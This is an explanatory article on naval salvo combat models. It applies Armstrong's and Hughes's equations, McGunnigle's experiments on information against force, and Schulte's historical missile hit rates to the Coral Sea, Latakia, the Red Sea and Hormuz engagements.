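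Red's return fire is uncertain because missiles may miss and because the number of Red ships that will survive to launch them is unknown. Armstrong's sequential model includes both uncertainties. In one case, four Blue ships strike six Red ships first, and each missile and each interception has a 67 per cent chance of success. The basic equations give Blue's losses as about 2.8 ships. Over 10,000 simulated battles, Blue lost an average of 2.64 ships. It lost all four in 12.5 per cent of the battles and none in 0.8 per cent.

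These figures assume that each missile succeeds or fails independently. *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model* (Armstrong 2011) gives an example where this does not hold, in which an attacker aims a whole salvo in the wrong direction. If two missiles each have an even chance of hitting and are independent, both hit 25 per cent of the time and both miss 25 per cent of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, both figures rise to 50 per cent.

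The average is one hit in each case, but in a first strike, linked missiles are more likely both to disarm the enemy completely and to leave him untouched and alerted. In Armstrong's tests, the model understated the spread of losses by about 29 per cent when missiles were moderately linked. An attacker who relies on a single source of targeting data should expect results closer to all or nothing.

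### The Battle of the Coral Sea

The main real battle to which the sequential model has been applied is the Coral Sea in May 1942, the first battle fought between aircraft carriers. Japan had sent an invasion force towards Port Moresby in New Guinea, protected by two large carriers, and the United States sent two carriers to stop it. The Royal Australian Navy's *Battles of Coral Sea and Midway* lists the main strikes, on 8 May, as simultaneous. The Japanese carrier *Shokaku* was put out of action, the American carrier *Lexington* sank and the *Yorktown* was damaged. The invasion did not go ahead.

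Armstrong and Powell (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea*, treated each bomber as a missile and each fighter as an interceptor. They used these inputs:

| Input | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 2 | 2 |
| Bombers per carrier | 47 | 33 |
| Chance that a bomber reaches the enemy fleet | 50% | 77% |
| Fighters per carrier | 17 | 20.5 |
| Chance that a fighter stops a bomber | 35% | 5% |
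| Share of an enemy carrier disabled by each bomber that gets through | 0.032 | 0.048 |

Armstrong later used the same inputs to change the order of the strikes and the number of American carriers. In the results below, the Japanese always have two carriers, and the losses are averages:

| US carriers | Order | US carriers lost | Japanese carriers lost | Japanese minus US losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
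| 1 | US first | 0.99 | 0.69 | −0.30 |
| 1 | Together | 1.00 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| 1 | US second | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | US first | 0.17 | 1.44 | +1.27 |
| 2 | Together | 1.82 | 1.44 | −0.38 |
| 2 | US second | 1.82 | 0.10 | −1.72 |
| 3 | US first | 0.00 | 1.98 | +1.98 |
| 3 | Together | 1.57 | 1.98 | +0.41 |
| 3 | US second | 1.57 | 1.01 | −0.56 |
| 4 | US first | 0.00 | 2.00 | +2.00 |
| 4 | Together | 1.29 | 2.00 | +0.71 |
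| 4 | US second | 1.29 | 1.88 | +0.59 |

With two carriers, striking first cuts average American losses from 1.82 to 0.17. It also cuts the chance of losing both carriers from 31 per cent to zero and raises the chance of losing nothing from zero to 38 per cent.

In a full Japanese raid, 51 bombers reach the American fleet, and American fighters stop about 12 of them, less than a quarter. If the Americans strike first, Japan has the equivalent of 0.56 of a carrier left, which can send about 14 bombers. The American fighters can still stop about 12, which is now nearly all of the raid.

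Striking first with the original two carriers raises the difference in losses from −0.38 to +1.27, while adding a third carrier and keeping the strikes simultaneous raises it only to +0.41. Armstrong and Powell also tried other changes to the American force, with both sides still striking together. Doubling the chance that a fighter stops a bomber raised the difference to +0.15, and sailing the two carriers far enough apart that the Japanese attacked only one raised it to +0.44. Combining a third carrier, more fighters on each carrier and better interception raised it only to +0.99.

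Striking first makes a bigger difference when the goal is to lose no carriers. For a 95 per cent chance of that, the Americans would have needed 11 carriers in a simultaneous exchange but only three if they struck first.

The table also contradicts the claim that the first strike decides a battle regardless of strength. A lone American carrier gains almost nothing by striking first rather than simultaneously. It disables 0.69 of a Japanese carrier on average, and the remaining Japanese force can still send about 33 bombers, more than enough to disable the lone carrier. Compared with striking second, the American carrier gains only the chance to do some damage.

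Four American carriers do better than two Japanese carriers even when the Japanese strike first. The Americans lose 1.29 carriers and then disable 1.88. With three carriers striking second, the Americans lose more ships than the Japanese, but each side loses about half its fleet. The order of strikes affects the outcome most clearly when each side has two carriers, where the results range from a heavy American defeat to a clear American victory depending on who strikes first.

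A first strike also has to be strong enough to work. The inputs give the Americans a disarming ratio of about 1.37, so they needed three carriers to disarm two Japanese carriers. In the table, two American carriers that strike first leave Japan with about half a carrier on average, and three leave it with almost nothing. Armstrong finds that an extra carrier adds most when the Americans strike first, because the additional bombers help destroy the enemy before it can strike back.

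Armstrong and Powell obtained most of the model's inputs from the battle itself, treating its actual outcome as the average one. For example, 47 of the 94 American bombers reached the Japanese fleet, so they set the probability of reaching it at 50 per cent. Three American bombs hit, so they spread three hits over the 45 bombers that got through. The model's average losses of 1.82 American and 1.44 Japanese carriers therefore had to resemble the real ones, and the resemblance is no evidence that the model is right. Any luck in the real battle is also built into the inputs.

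Armstrong and Powell also ran a version in which whole squadrons succeeded or failed together. Average losses were similar, at about 1.5 carriers on each side, but the range was much wider. In nine battles out of ten, each side lost anywhere from none to both of its carriers, compared with about 1.5 to 2 for the Americans and 1.2 to 1.7 for the Japanese when each aircraft succeeded or failed independently. They think the truth lies somewhere in between, because aircraft in a squadron flew through the same cloud and anti-aircraft fire. Armstrong's table for the different orders treats aircraft as independent, so an actual first strike would have been less dependable than the average loss of 0.17 carriers implies.

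### How far the sequential model has been checked

Armstrong tested his sequential equations against simulated battles. Four Blue ships always fired first, and he varied the number of Red ships from 2 to 10. He also tried three success rates for missiles and three for interceptions. He simulated each of the 81 combinations 10,000 times.

The equations matched the simulations closely. Across the 81 combinations, the average loss they gave differed from the simulated average by a mean of 0.001 ships and never by more than 0.06. They overestimated the chance that Blue would lose every ship by 1.4 percentage points on average and 5.7 at worst.

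The test shows that Armstrong's shortcuts cause little error in the calculations. The simulation used the same rules of combat as the equations, so it could not show whether those rules describe a real battle. In his 2011 study, Armstrong calls checking the calculations verification and checking the rules against real battles validation, and he attempts only verification. Validation would require comparing predictions with many real missile battles, and there have been few.

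The test also left out the kind of battle in which first strikes matter most. All 81 combinations had moderate lethality, because heavy losses and overkill at high lethality could have hidden errors. All the missiles were independent, although linked missiles had caused problems for Armstrong's simultaneous model. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate for a strike by a few ships with very powerful salvoes that all rely on the same information.

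Neither side struck first on 8 May 1942, so the rows of the Coral Sea table in which one side does are hypothetical. Armstrong suggests applying the model to Midway and the Philippine Sea, where the strikes came one after the other. That would be a harder test, provided the inputs were not taken from the results of those battles.

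## Adding scouting, surprise and hiding

Hughes's model accounts for imperfect knowledge and surprise with two terms. Scouting effectiveness (σ) multiplies a side's missiles, and readiness (δ) multiplies its interceptions:

Red's losses = (Blue's σ × βB − Red's δ × yA) / w

Blue's losses = (Red's σ × αA − Blue's δ × zB) / x

When every σ and δ equals 1, these equations reduce to those in the earlier sections. Lower values can change the outcome of a battle. In the four-against-four example, each side fires 16 missiles, stops 8 and loses 2.67 ships. Suppose Red knows only enough about Blue's position to use half its missiles. It fires 8, and Blue stops them all and loses nothing, while Red still loses 2.67 ships. Halving Red's scouting effectiveness prevents all damage to Blue because the first 8 missiles in any Red salvo only use up Blue's interceptors.

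Surprise lowers the defender's readiness, so the defender stops fewer missiles. If Red's crews expect no attack and their readiness is zero, all 16 of Blue's missiles hit, 4 more than Blue needs to put the four Red ships out of action. A readiness of 0.5 would also be low enough, since Red would then stop 4 missiles and take exactly the 12 hits needed.

### Why scouting has a ceiling

Neither term can exceed 1, because each is a share of something the side already has. A fleet with a scouting effectiveness of 1 aims every accurate missile it can fire at a real target. Better sensors, including any that AI might provide, can't give it more missiles. They may make more of its missiles accurate, which the model counts as higher striking power, but the number of missiles on board limits that gain too.

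Better scouting therefore helps a side more when its current scouting is poor. With perfect scouting, a fleet that can now use a quarter of its missiles could fire four times as many, while one that can already use 90 per cent could fire only a ninth more.

Adding the two terms to the disarming ratio gives:

B/A ≥ (w + δy) / (σβ)

Here σ is Blue's scouting effectiveness and δ is Red's readiness. For the ships in the example, the number of Blue ships needed for each Red ship is:

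| Blue's scouting effectiveness | Red fully ready | Red half ready | Red completely surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The top right-hand figure, 0.75, is the lowest possible ratio. With perfect scouting and complete surprise, the formula reduces to w/β, the hits needed to disable one Red ship divided by the missiles each Blue ship fires. Three Blue ships can then beat four Red ones, because all 12 of their missiles hit and 12 hits are enough to disable all four Red ships.

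One Blue ship with the same knowledge and surprise fires 4 missiles, which put only 1.33 Red ships out of action. The remaining 2.67 ships reply with about 11 missiles. The Blue ship stops 2 and is hit by about 9, when three hits are enough to disable it. To beat four Red ships alone, it would have to fire 12 accurate missiles instead of 4.

Two Blue ships would do better than the ratio suggests. They disable 2.67 Red ships, and the remaining Red force fires back about 5 missiles. Blue stops 4 of them and loses less than half a ship.

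Surprise helps most against ships that depend on their interceptors. The heavily armed ships described earlier stop 18 missiles each, but two hits knock them out. An attacker needs one ship for each of them if they are alert, but only one for every ten if surprise is complete. If it took 20 hits to knock out the same ships, surprise would reduce the ratio only from 1.9 attackers per defender to 1, because staying power protects a ship even when its crew does not know it is under attack.

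Blue can also avoid a return salvo if Red's surviving ships cannot find it, since their scouting effectiveness is then zero. This is less secure than disarming Red, because Red may find Blue after the first salvo, whereas a ship that is out of action stays out for the rest of the battle.

### Information against numbers

These equations make scouting look as valuable as firepower, since σ and β multiply each other. In his 1999 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Exploratory Analysis of the Military Value of Information and Force*, US Navy lieutenant McGunnigle tested whether that holds when the information is more specific than a single number. Hughes was one of the thesis's two readers.

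His first experiment was a game against a computer. Each side has ten units, with strengths from 1 to 10, and places one in each of ten positions. The stronger unit wins its position, and the side with more positions wins the game. A player with an information advantage sees what the opponent has placed in one, two or three positions. A player with a force advantage gets one or two points added to the strength of every unit. The best way to use the information is to answer each revealed unit with one that is a point stronger, or with the weakest unit if the opponent has placed a 10.

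McGunnigle simulated 100,000 games for each case, using the best play. He then had 30 naval officers, Marine officers and senior Defense Department analysts play each case five times. Ties do not count as wins:

| Player's advantage | Games won with best play | Games won by the 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 31% |
| One enemy position revealed | 47% | 39% |
| Two positions revealed | 68% | 64% |
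| Three positions revealed | 86% | 77% |
| One extra point per unit | 69% | 68% |
| Two extra points per unit | 92% | 91% |

The participants won about as often as they should have when they had stronger units, because unit placement makes no difference then. They won less often than they could have when they had information, and the shortfalls with one and three revealed positions are too large to explain by chance.

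Afterwards McGunnigle asked them to compare the advantages. Thirteen thought that seeing one enemy position was better than an extra point per unit, eight thought it was equally good, and only nine correctly said it was worse. When he asked about seeing two positions, 26 preferred the information. That second mistake is small because the two advantages are almost equal. In the first comparison they differ by more than 20 percentage points, yet 21 of the 30 people missed this after playing every case several times. A game with ten numbered units is very different from a battle, so the experiment is better evidence of a bias towards information than of how much information is worth in war.

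The second experiment used a version of Hughes's model that includes chance, in which each ship defends only itself and missiles fall at random among the enemy's ships. McGunnigle set up 120 battles between forces of two to six ships of the same kind, varying how many missiles each ship fired, stopped and could survive. He ran each battle 1,000 times, for one, two and three exchanges of fire. Giving Blue one or two more ships improved its results in every case.

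He then took away the extra ships and gave Blue different kinds of information:

| What Blue knows, or Red does not | Effect on Blue's results |
|---|---|
| Blue knows how many missiles each Red ship can stop | Better in every case |
| Blue also knows how many hits each Red ship can take | Usually better, sometimes worse |
| Blue also knows which Red ships are already out of action | Usually better, sometimes worse |
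| Red cannot see Blue at first, so Blue's first salvo gets no reply | Better in every case, by a large margin |
| Red can see only half of Blue's ships at first | Sometimes better, sometimes much worse |

Information hurt Blue in the second and third rows because of how Blue used it. Blue aimed enough missiles at particular ships to disable them and left the others untouched, while Red's random fire damaged most of Blue's fleet. Red's few intact ships then fought better than Blue's many damaged ones. McGunnigle's targeting rule was sensible but not the best possible, and he expected that a commander who understood the problem could correct it.

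The harm in the last row has a different cause, which is that poor scouting can make an attacker concentrate its fire by accident. Suppose that four Blue ships can each stop 2 missiles, and that four Red ships fire 2 missiles each. If Red sees the whole Blue fleet and spreads its fire evenly, each Blue ship faces 2 missiles and stops both. If Red sees only two Blue ships, it fires all 8 missiles at them. Each of the two faces 4 missiles, stops 2 and takes 2 hits, and Blue loses the equivalent of 1.33 ships.

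The third experiment matched one or two large American warships, equipped with the Aegis air-defence system, against more numerous small coastal craft. Each large ship can fire up to four salvos of four accurate missiles. It has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each incoming missile and survives until the second hit. A coastal craft fires one missile per salvo, has a 66 per cent chance of stopping a single incoming missile, and goes out of action at the first hit. Both sides fire at the same time.

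Against eight coastal craft, the large ship kept 16 per cent of its fighting power on average after four salvos, while the coastal craft kept 64 per cent. When McGunnigle gave the ship perfect knowledge of where the craft were, what they could do and which of them it had already disabled, it kept 22 per cent and the craft kept 41 per cent, so the ship still lost. Adding two coastal craft hurt the ship more than the information had helped it. The coastal force's surviving share was 4 times the ship's with eight craft and no information advantage, and 6.4 times with ten craft, even though the ship had perfect information. Information made the most difference when the sides were more evenly matched. If the eight craft had no defences, the battle was about even without information and a clear win for the large ship with it.

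McGunnigle concluded that the value of more force is definite, while the value of even perfect information is uncertain. This appears to contradict Hughes's advice to commanders to "fire effectively first". Cowden explains in *Distributed Maritime Operations* that the advice means hitting the enemy before he can launch, which the side that scouts better gets to do.

The two views mostly concern different kinds of information. In McGunnigle's second experiment, the kinds with mixed results were mainly about how to divide fire among ships Blue had already found. The kind that let Blue fire without a reply helped in all 120 cases, as Hughes would expect. In the third experiment, the large ship's knowledge never let it fire first. McGunnigle wrote that the ship could be sure of escaping serious damage only if it knew enough to destroy all the coastal craft before they fired.

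Even then the ship would need enough missiles. Each coastal craft can stop at most one, so two missiles aimed at the same craft are certain to disable it. A first salvo of four would disable two of the eight craft, and the other six would fire back. If the ship could fire all 16 of its missiles in one salvo, it would disable all eight. Against ten craft it would need 20, four more than it carries.

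Later work at the same school reached similar conclusions. Haug (2004), in *Using Hughes' Salvo Model to Examine Ship Characteristics in Surface Warfare*, gave one side either an extra ship, the ability of each ship to fire one more missile, intercept one more or absorb one more hit, or perfect knowledge of which enemy ships were already out of action. The knowledge helped least, but it became a significant advantage when missiles tended to bunch on the same targets, because a force that can see the damage avoids wasting missiles on disabled ships. Lucas and McGunnigle (2003), in *When Is Model Complexity Too Much*, used two simple models to compare the value of information and force, and argued that defence analysts neglect such models in favour of very large simulations.

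### Spreading out

A side that expects to see less than its enemy can try to make the enemy's information less useful, for example by dividing its fleet so that the enemy finds only part of it. Cowden, a retired US Navy captain who wrote a textbook with Cares, tested the idea of dividing the fleet because the Navy had adopted it as its main operating concept.

He starts with two fleets of six ships. Each ship fires 8 missiles, stops 6 and survives until it has taken 2.64 hits. If both fleets fire together, each loses 4.55 ships. He then divides one fleet into two groups of three:

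| Situation | Divided fleet loses | Concentrated fleet loses |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups fire, and the enemy can target both | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| The enemy finds and fights one group alone | 3 | 0 |
| The enemy finds one group, but both groups fire at it | 3 | 4.55 |
| The enemy finds one group and hits it first, and the other group replies | 3 | 0 |

Dividing the fleet helps only in the third row, when the enemy sees one group and both groups manage to combine their fire. It then saves about one and a half ships. In the other cases it does no better or much worse, because three ships fire only 24 missiles at a fleet that can stop 36. For the same reason, one group firing first would do no damage.

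The split fleet therefore depends heavily on communications. If jamming or poor coordination stops its groups from firing together, the fleet loses in every case Cowden considers. He attributes the one successful case to hiding and scouting, with the first group serving as bait.

### Decoys

Decoys need less coordination. In Cowden's example, if each ship could lure away one more missile, the number that got through would fall from 12 to 6, halving the fleet's losses.

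Decoys that work before the enemy fires reduce his scouting effectiveness. Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model With Area Fire*, describes a warship that deploys three radar decoys. An attacker who cannot tell the decoys from the ship aims only a quarter of his missiles at the real ship. In the table of disarming ratios above, this raises the number of ships needed for each alert enemy ship from 1.25 to 5, so an attacker would need 20 ships instead of 5 to disarm four.

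The enemy can also use what he learns about the attacker. Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, studies a game in which each player prepares one of two actions, gets an uncertain report of what the other has prepared, and can change plans before acting. They fight only when both find their reports favourable. If one player's reports are right three quarters of the time and the other's two thirds, the first player wins 60 per cent of the fights. He would expect to win 75 per cent if he failed to account for his rival's reports.

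A player who holds the initiative, and so can force a fight at a chosen moment, has better odds. Suppose both sides' reports are right two thirds of the time. Each wins half the fights when both must agree to fight, but a player with the initiative wins two thirds, or four fifths if they can also withdraw from unfavourable fights.

Kuhle then lets players send false signals. In the game where one side holds the initiative, a decoy that replaces the true report a quarter of the time cuts that side's chance of winning from two thirds to a half, which cancels the initiative. Kuhle argues that decoys are worth most against an opponent who holds the initiative. With these numbers, however, they reduce the opponent's chance of winning by a sixth whether or not it holds the initiative.

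### Making the enemy fire at an area

A side that hides well enough may leave the enemy knowing only roughly where it is. The enemy then has to fire at an area and hope. Suppose four Red ships lie somewhere among 20 possible positions, and each missile covers one position. Only a fifth of Blue's missiles will head for a real ship. Armstrong's equation for this case is:

Red's losses = (nA × βB − yA) / w

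Here n is the share of the area that one missile covers (1/20 in this example). The product nA replaces scouting effectiveness, so Blue's fire becomes more effective as Red puts more ships into the same area.

Blue now has to fire enough missiles at every position to disable whatever might be there. That means five missiles at each of 20 positions, or 100 missiles, which takes 25 ships. Blue needs the same 25 ships whether Red has one ship hidden among those positions or 20. If Blue knew exactly where the four Red ships were, five ships would be enough. Complete surprise would reduce the requirement only from 25 ships to 15.

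Armstrong shows that an attacker with fewer missiles should concentrate them on a few positions. Suppose four Blue ships fire 16 missiles. If they spread them evenly, no position gets more than one, and any Red ship there stops it. They should instead fire at three positions, with at least five missiles at each. Red then loses 0.6 of a ship on average, and about half the time there is no Red ship at any of the three positions. If Blue knew Red's exact positions, the same 16 missiles would disable three ships.

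Armstrong also compares forces of different quality. Each strong ship fires 6 missiles, stops 2 and survives until the second hit, while each weak ship fires 4, stops 1 and is out of action after one hit. If both sides can see each other, the weak fleet needs 1.73 ships for each strong one to reach parity. If the strong fleet has to fire at an area 20 times larger than one missile covers, while the weak fleet can still aim, 2.4 weak ships match 4 strong ones.

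The advantage of being hidden shrinks as the forces grow. When the strong fleet grows by 25 per cent, from four ships to five, the weak fleet needs 56 per cent more ships, or 3.75 in total. The larger salvo covers each position with more missiles, and there are more hidden ships for it to hit.

Hiding can also be the wrong choice for a side that relies on numbers. If neither fleet can see the other, the fleet with weaker ships needs three for each strong ship, compared with 1.73 when both can aim. Blind fire makes the quality of each ship matter more relative to the number of ships. Armstrong therefore advises a side with many weak units to locate its opponent precisely, even if that risks giving away its own position.

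Mahon (2007) first proposed adding area fire to the salvo model, in *A Littoral Combat Model for Land-Sea Missile Engagements*, a study of ships fighting missile launchers on a coast. He found that accurate missiles could often overcome the launchers and that attacking effectively first was still an important advantage. Naval guns firing into an area were a serious weakness unless the ships used them in large volume and had strong defences. According to Armstrong, between 0.4 and 8 per cent of the shells in Mahon's examples headed for a real target.

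### Bringing more ships

Numbers work against even a perfectly informed enemy, because the ceiling on scouting leaves him with a fixed number of missiles. Four Blue ships that take Red completely by surprise score 16 hits, enough to disable 5.33 ships:

| Red ships | Red ships that can reply | Blue ships lost (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 3.56 |
| 12 | 6.67 | 4 |

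Red's return fire does little damage to Blue when Red has eight ships, but destroys most of Blue's fleet when Red has ten. McGunnigle's large warship had the same problem when he increased the number of coastal craft from eight to ten. A claim that better information would let a small force defeat a large one should therefore include how many missiles the small force can fire at once, as well as what it can see.

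### The Battle of Latakia

The first battle in which both sides had missile-armed ships took place off the Syrian port of Latakia on the night of 6 October 1973, at the start of the Yom Kippur War. Armstrong's paper on sequential fire lists it as a case where longer-ranged weapons allowed one side to strike without reply. Readers could take this to mean that the side with the longer range won, but it lost.

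The U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapon Systems* (1976), written less than three years later, gives the Syrians' Soviet-built Styx missile a range of more than 25 nautical miles and the Israeli Gabriel about 12. Pinko, who served in the Israeli Navy for 23 years, gives about 24 and 11 in *Orit*. Israel later introduced a Gabriel with a range of 22 miles, which may have added to the confusion. According to the naval journal *Revista de Marina* (1974), the Styx's only advantages over the Gabriel were its longer range and heavier warhead.

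Israel had known about the problem for years. In 1967 an Egyptian missile boat sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Styx missiles. Israel's navy then switched to small missile boats, which would have to cross the Styx's range before they could fire. The crossing would take 20 to 30 minutes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Navy*. The navy's chief electronics officer, Herut Tsemach, had no Styx to examine, so he had to guess how its radar worked. He proposed jamming it and firing rockets filled with chaff, strips of aluminium that reflect radar and create false targets.

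The navy initially assumed that the Styx could not home in on vessels as small as its missile boats. In May 1970, Egyptian missiles sank the *Orit*, an Israeli fishing boat about 20 metres long. According to Pinko, Israeli engineers studied the signals the navy had recorded during the attack, concluded that small boats were at risk too, and redesigned the countermeasures. Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats Out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020) notes that only combat could show whether they worked, and that a wrong guess would have ended the war at sea quickly.

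Five Israeli boats approached Latakia on the first night of the war. Heller writes in *The Impact of Insignificance* that they sank a torpedo boat and a minesweeper, then found three Syrian missile boats, which fired eight Styx missiles at them. Chaff drew all eight away. The Israelis closed in, fired 11 Gabriel missiles and scored six hits. They sank the three missile boats in about 25 minutes and lost nobody.

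The Syrians had reason to expect a better result. Their three boats carried eight missiles in all, four on one boat and two on each of the others. A Styx has a warhead of about 500 kilograms, and the Israeli boats displaced only a few hundred tons, so one hit would probably have been enough to disable each boat. If the Israelis had had no defence, eight accurate missiles would have been three more than the Syrians needed to disable all five boats. By the formula, the Syrians had enough ships to disarm their enemy, and they fired first, from beyond Israeli range. But they had used all their missiles by the time the Israelis were close enough to fire.

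The Israelis had planned for this. They fired chaff early to tempt the enemy into shooting from as far away as possible, which gave them more time to deal with the incoming missiles. They also scouted better, even though they had no reconnaissance aircraft. Their receivers could track the Syrian radars without revealing Israeli positions, and the Arab navies helped by leaving their radars on and talking over open radio.

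An analyst could model the countermeasures in two ways. If the analyst treats chaff as a kind of interception, as in Cowden's example, each boat can divert only so many missiles, and a large enough salvo will get through. If the analyst assumes chaff fools the missiles' homing radar, it reduces the number of accurate missiles in the whole salvo, and firing more may not help. Heller counts 52 Styx fired at Israeli boats during the war, and all of them missed. This looks more like the result of one cause affecting every missile than 52 separate failures.

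Before 1973, the Styx had sunk the *Eilat* and the *Orit*, and in 1971 Indian boats had used it to sink a destroyer, a minesweeper and a merchant ship off Karachi. But those ships lacked the countermeasures that the Israelis had developed by 1973. Anyone who estimated the missile's accuracy from the earlier attacks would have greatly overestimated the Syrians' striking power.

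## Estimating the inputs from real missile attacks

Based on their launchers, the Syrian boats at Latakia had a striking power of eight, but in the battle it was zero. Anyone using the equations before a war has to estimate how much of a weapon's performance on paper it will achieve in combat.

Some inputs are easy to find, such as the number of missile launchers on a ship. But striking power includes only accurate missiles, so the analyst also needs the probability that a missile hits a target that doesn't defend itself. Defensive power and staying power are harder to judge from outside. Hughes treats designers' figures as an upper limit and adds a multiplier between 0 and 1 for training, because crews seldom achieve the full performance the design allows. For more realistic numbers, he and his students turned to past attacks.

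### Schulte's count of missile attacks

John Schulte, a US Navy lieutenant whose thesis Hughes supervised, made the best-known count. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) catalogues 25 incidents, from the sinking of the *Eilat* in 1967 to an American carrier's accidental missile strike on a Turkish destroyer in 1992. Schulte recorded how many missiles each attacker fired and how many hit, and divided the targets into three classes. Defenceless targets, mostly merchant ships, had no means of stopping a missile. Defendable targets had the means but did not use them, because of surprise, inattention or broken equipment. Defended targets fired at the missiles, jammed them, decoyed them or manoeuvred to avoid them.

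| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate, all years | Hit rate from 4 May 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% | 98% |
| Defendable | 38 | 26 | 68% | 63% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% | 45% |

The half hit is a near miss that sank the fishing boat *Orit*. The later period begins with the Argentine attack on the British destroyer *Sheffield*.

Decoys and jamming provided most of the defense. Schulte found only one confirmed case of a ship shooting down an anti-ship missile, in 1991, when the British destroyer *Gloucester* destroyed one fired at the American battleship *Missouri*.

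A few episodes dominate these averages. Of the 63 missiles fired at defenceless ships, 53 were Exocets aimed at tankers and freighters in the Iran–Iraq war, and 52 of those hit. Of the 121 fired at defended ships, 97 were fired in the 1973 war. Israel's Gabriels hit with 19 of 50, or 38 per cent, and the Arab navies' Styxes with none of 47, so the overall figure of 26 per cent is a poor estimate for either missile.

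Schulte concluded that the trend favoured the missile, because the hit rate against defended ships had risen to 45 per cent. That figure comes from nine hits by 20 missiles. Five of the nine were Standard missiles that American warships fired at a single Iranian patrol boat in 1988, and without them the rate is 4 in 15, or 27 per cent. Starting the period one day earlier would add four British missiles, all of which hit Argentine patrol boats, and raise the rate to 54 per cent. Even if the 20 missiles were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 23 to 68 per cent.

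The hit rate also can't go straight into the equations, because it combines the missile's accuracy with the target's defence. To separate them, Schulte pooled the ships that did nothing to stop the missiles. These took 83.5 hits from 101 missiles, so he put an unopposed missile's chance of hitting at 83 per cent. Dividing the 26 per cent hit rate against defended ships by this figure shows that 32 per cent of accurate missiles got past the defences, so the defenders stopped 68 per cent. For attacks from May 1982 on, the same method puts the share stopped at 46 per cent.

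An analyst who skips this step subtracts the defence twice. Suppose four ships launch 16 missiles at four defended ships, and the analyst uses 26 per cent as the missiles' accuracy, which gives about 4.2 accurate missiles. If each defending ship can stop two, the calculated damage is zero. But those 4.2 missiles had already got past the defence. If three hits put a ship out of action, they would do 1.4 ships' worth of damage.

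### How many hits a ship can take

The warships in Schulte's data went out of action after 1.2 hits on average and sank after 1.8. He also fitted a curve to about 30 cases of damage, which gives staying power in hits by an Exocet or its equivalent:

Staying power = 0.0057 × (natural logarithm of displacement in tons)^2.66

This works out at about 0.7 hits for a ship of 400 tons, 1.6 for one of 4,000 and 1.9 for one of 7,000. A ship with more than 17 times the displacement can therefore take less than three times as many hits. Studies of the Second World War, summarised by Hughes, also found that the number of bombs and torpedoes needed to disable a ship rose much more slowly than its size.

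The curve is a rough guide. It accounts for 44 per cent of the variation, and it passes a standard test of fit only if Schulte sets aside two small vessels that were hit with far more firepower than necessary. In the Second World War data, too, similar amounts of ordnance did very different amounts of damage to similar ships. Schulte also warns against using his results for ships above 7,000 tons, because most of the ships hit were small.

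The ships in the standard example survive until the third hit, so they are tougher than any ship within the range that Schulte considered reliable. For a frigate of about 4,000 tons, 1.5 hits would be a better figure. Schulte estimated that a salvo of three Exocets would put an American Perry-class frigate out of action if it was surprised, and four would do so if it was alert. The difference is small because he assumed that the frigate could engage only one missile at a time.

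### Do the old records understate modern defences?

In 2022 Wills objected that analysts had kept refining the salvo equations without updating Schulte's 1994 figures for defence, which were still in use in 2018. Those figures came from attacks on small ships or ships that were not ready, and they predate most experience with modern systems such as Aegis.

Wills found few later attacks to add. Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* in 2006 and Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in 2022, and neither ship used its defences. In 2016 Yemen's Houthi rebels hit the unarmed *Swift*, a former US Navy vessel, and then attacked the American destroyers *Mason* and *Nitze*, which defended themselves successfully. Wills thinks little can be learned from these cases about how well a prepared modern warship would do. He suggests loading a retiring Aegis cruiser with defensive weapons, leaving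 it to run automatically and firing salvoes of real missiles at it.

Schulte would agree about the size of the ships, since he excluded the newest American cruisers and destroyers from his conclusions. The point about unready ships matters less to someone judging a first strike, because the attacker is trying to catch ships unready. The *Eilat*, the *Sheffield*, the *Stark* (an American frigate that an Iraqi aircraft hit in 1987), the *Hanit* and the *Moskva* all had defences and used none of them. These attacks are poor evidence of how many missiles an alert ship can stop, but good evidence that readiness can be close to zero. Averaging them with attacks on alert ships and using the result for both cases would be a mistake.

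### The Red Sea

From November 2023 the Houthis fired missiles at merchant ships in the Red Sea, and American and European warships defended the shipping. Writing for the Center for Maritime Strategy, Wills sorted the attacks up to March 2024 into Schulte's classes. He put the hit rate at zero for defended ships and roughly 2 to 5 per cent for merchant ships. The merchant ship figure is based on two ships hit out of 40 to 70 attacked.

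The figure for merchant ships is not comparable with Schulte's 91 per cent. It is based on ships attacked instead of missiles fired, and the merchant ships had warships nearby that could shoot down missiles, while the tankers in Schulte's data mostly sailed alone.

The zero for defended warships is better news for the defence, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the missiles were old designs or home-built, and the Houthis did not fire large salvoes. A run of successes can also be partly luck. If one missile in ten gets through on average, a navy will still stop 30 in a row about 4 per cent of the time. Wills cautions that the result depended on ships and crews in good condition, and notes that the Danish frigate *Iver Huitfeldt* had to leave the operation because its systems did not work together properly.

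### The Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran added attacks on larger and better-defended ships. On 7 May 2026 Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz, including the *Mason*, which the Houthis had attacked ten years earlier. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, said that "No U.S. assets were struck". Marine Link reported that Iran's joint military command accused the United States of breaking a ceasefire first by targeting an Iranian tanker and another ship.

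The two governments have contradicted each other about damage throughout the war. On 1 March Iran announced that its ballistic missiles had struck the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, and CENTCOM replied that they "didn't even come close". Long War Journal's *Iran claims strike on US warship* reports both statements and a later Iranian claim to have hit a frigate, which CENTCOM also denied. It notes that Iran has a record of falsely claiming successful attacks. On 10 June the US military again said that none of its warships had been struck (Pitas, 2026, *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*, Reuters).

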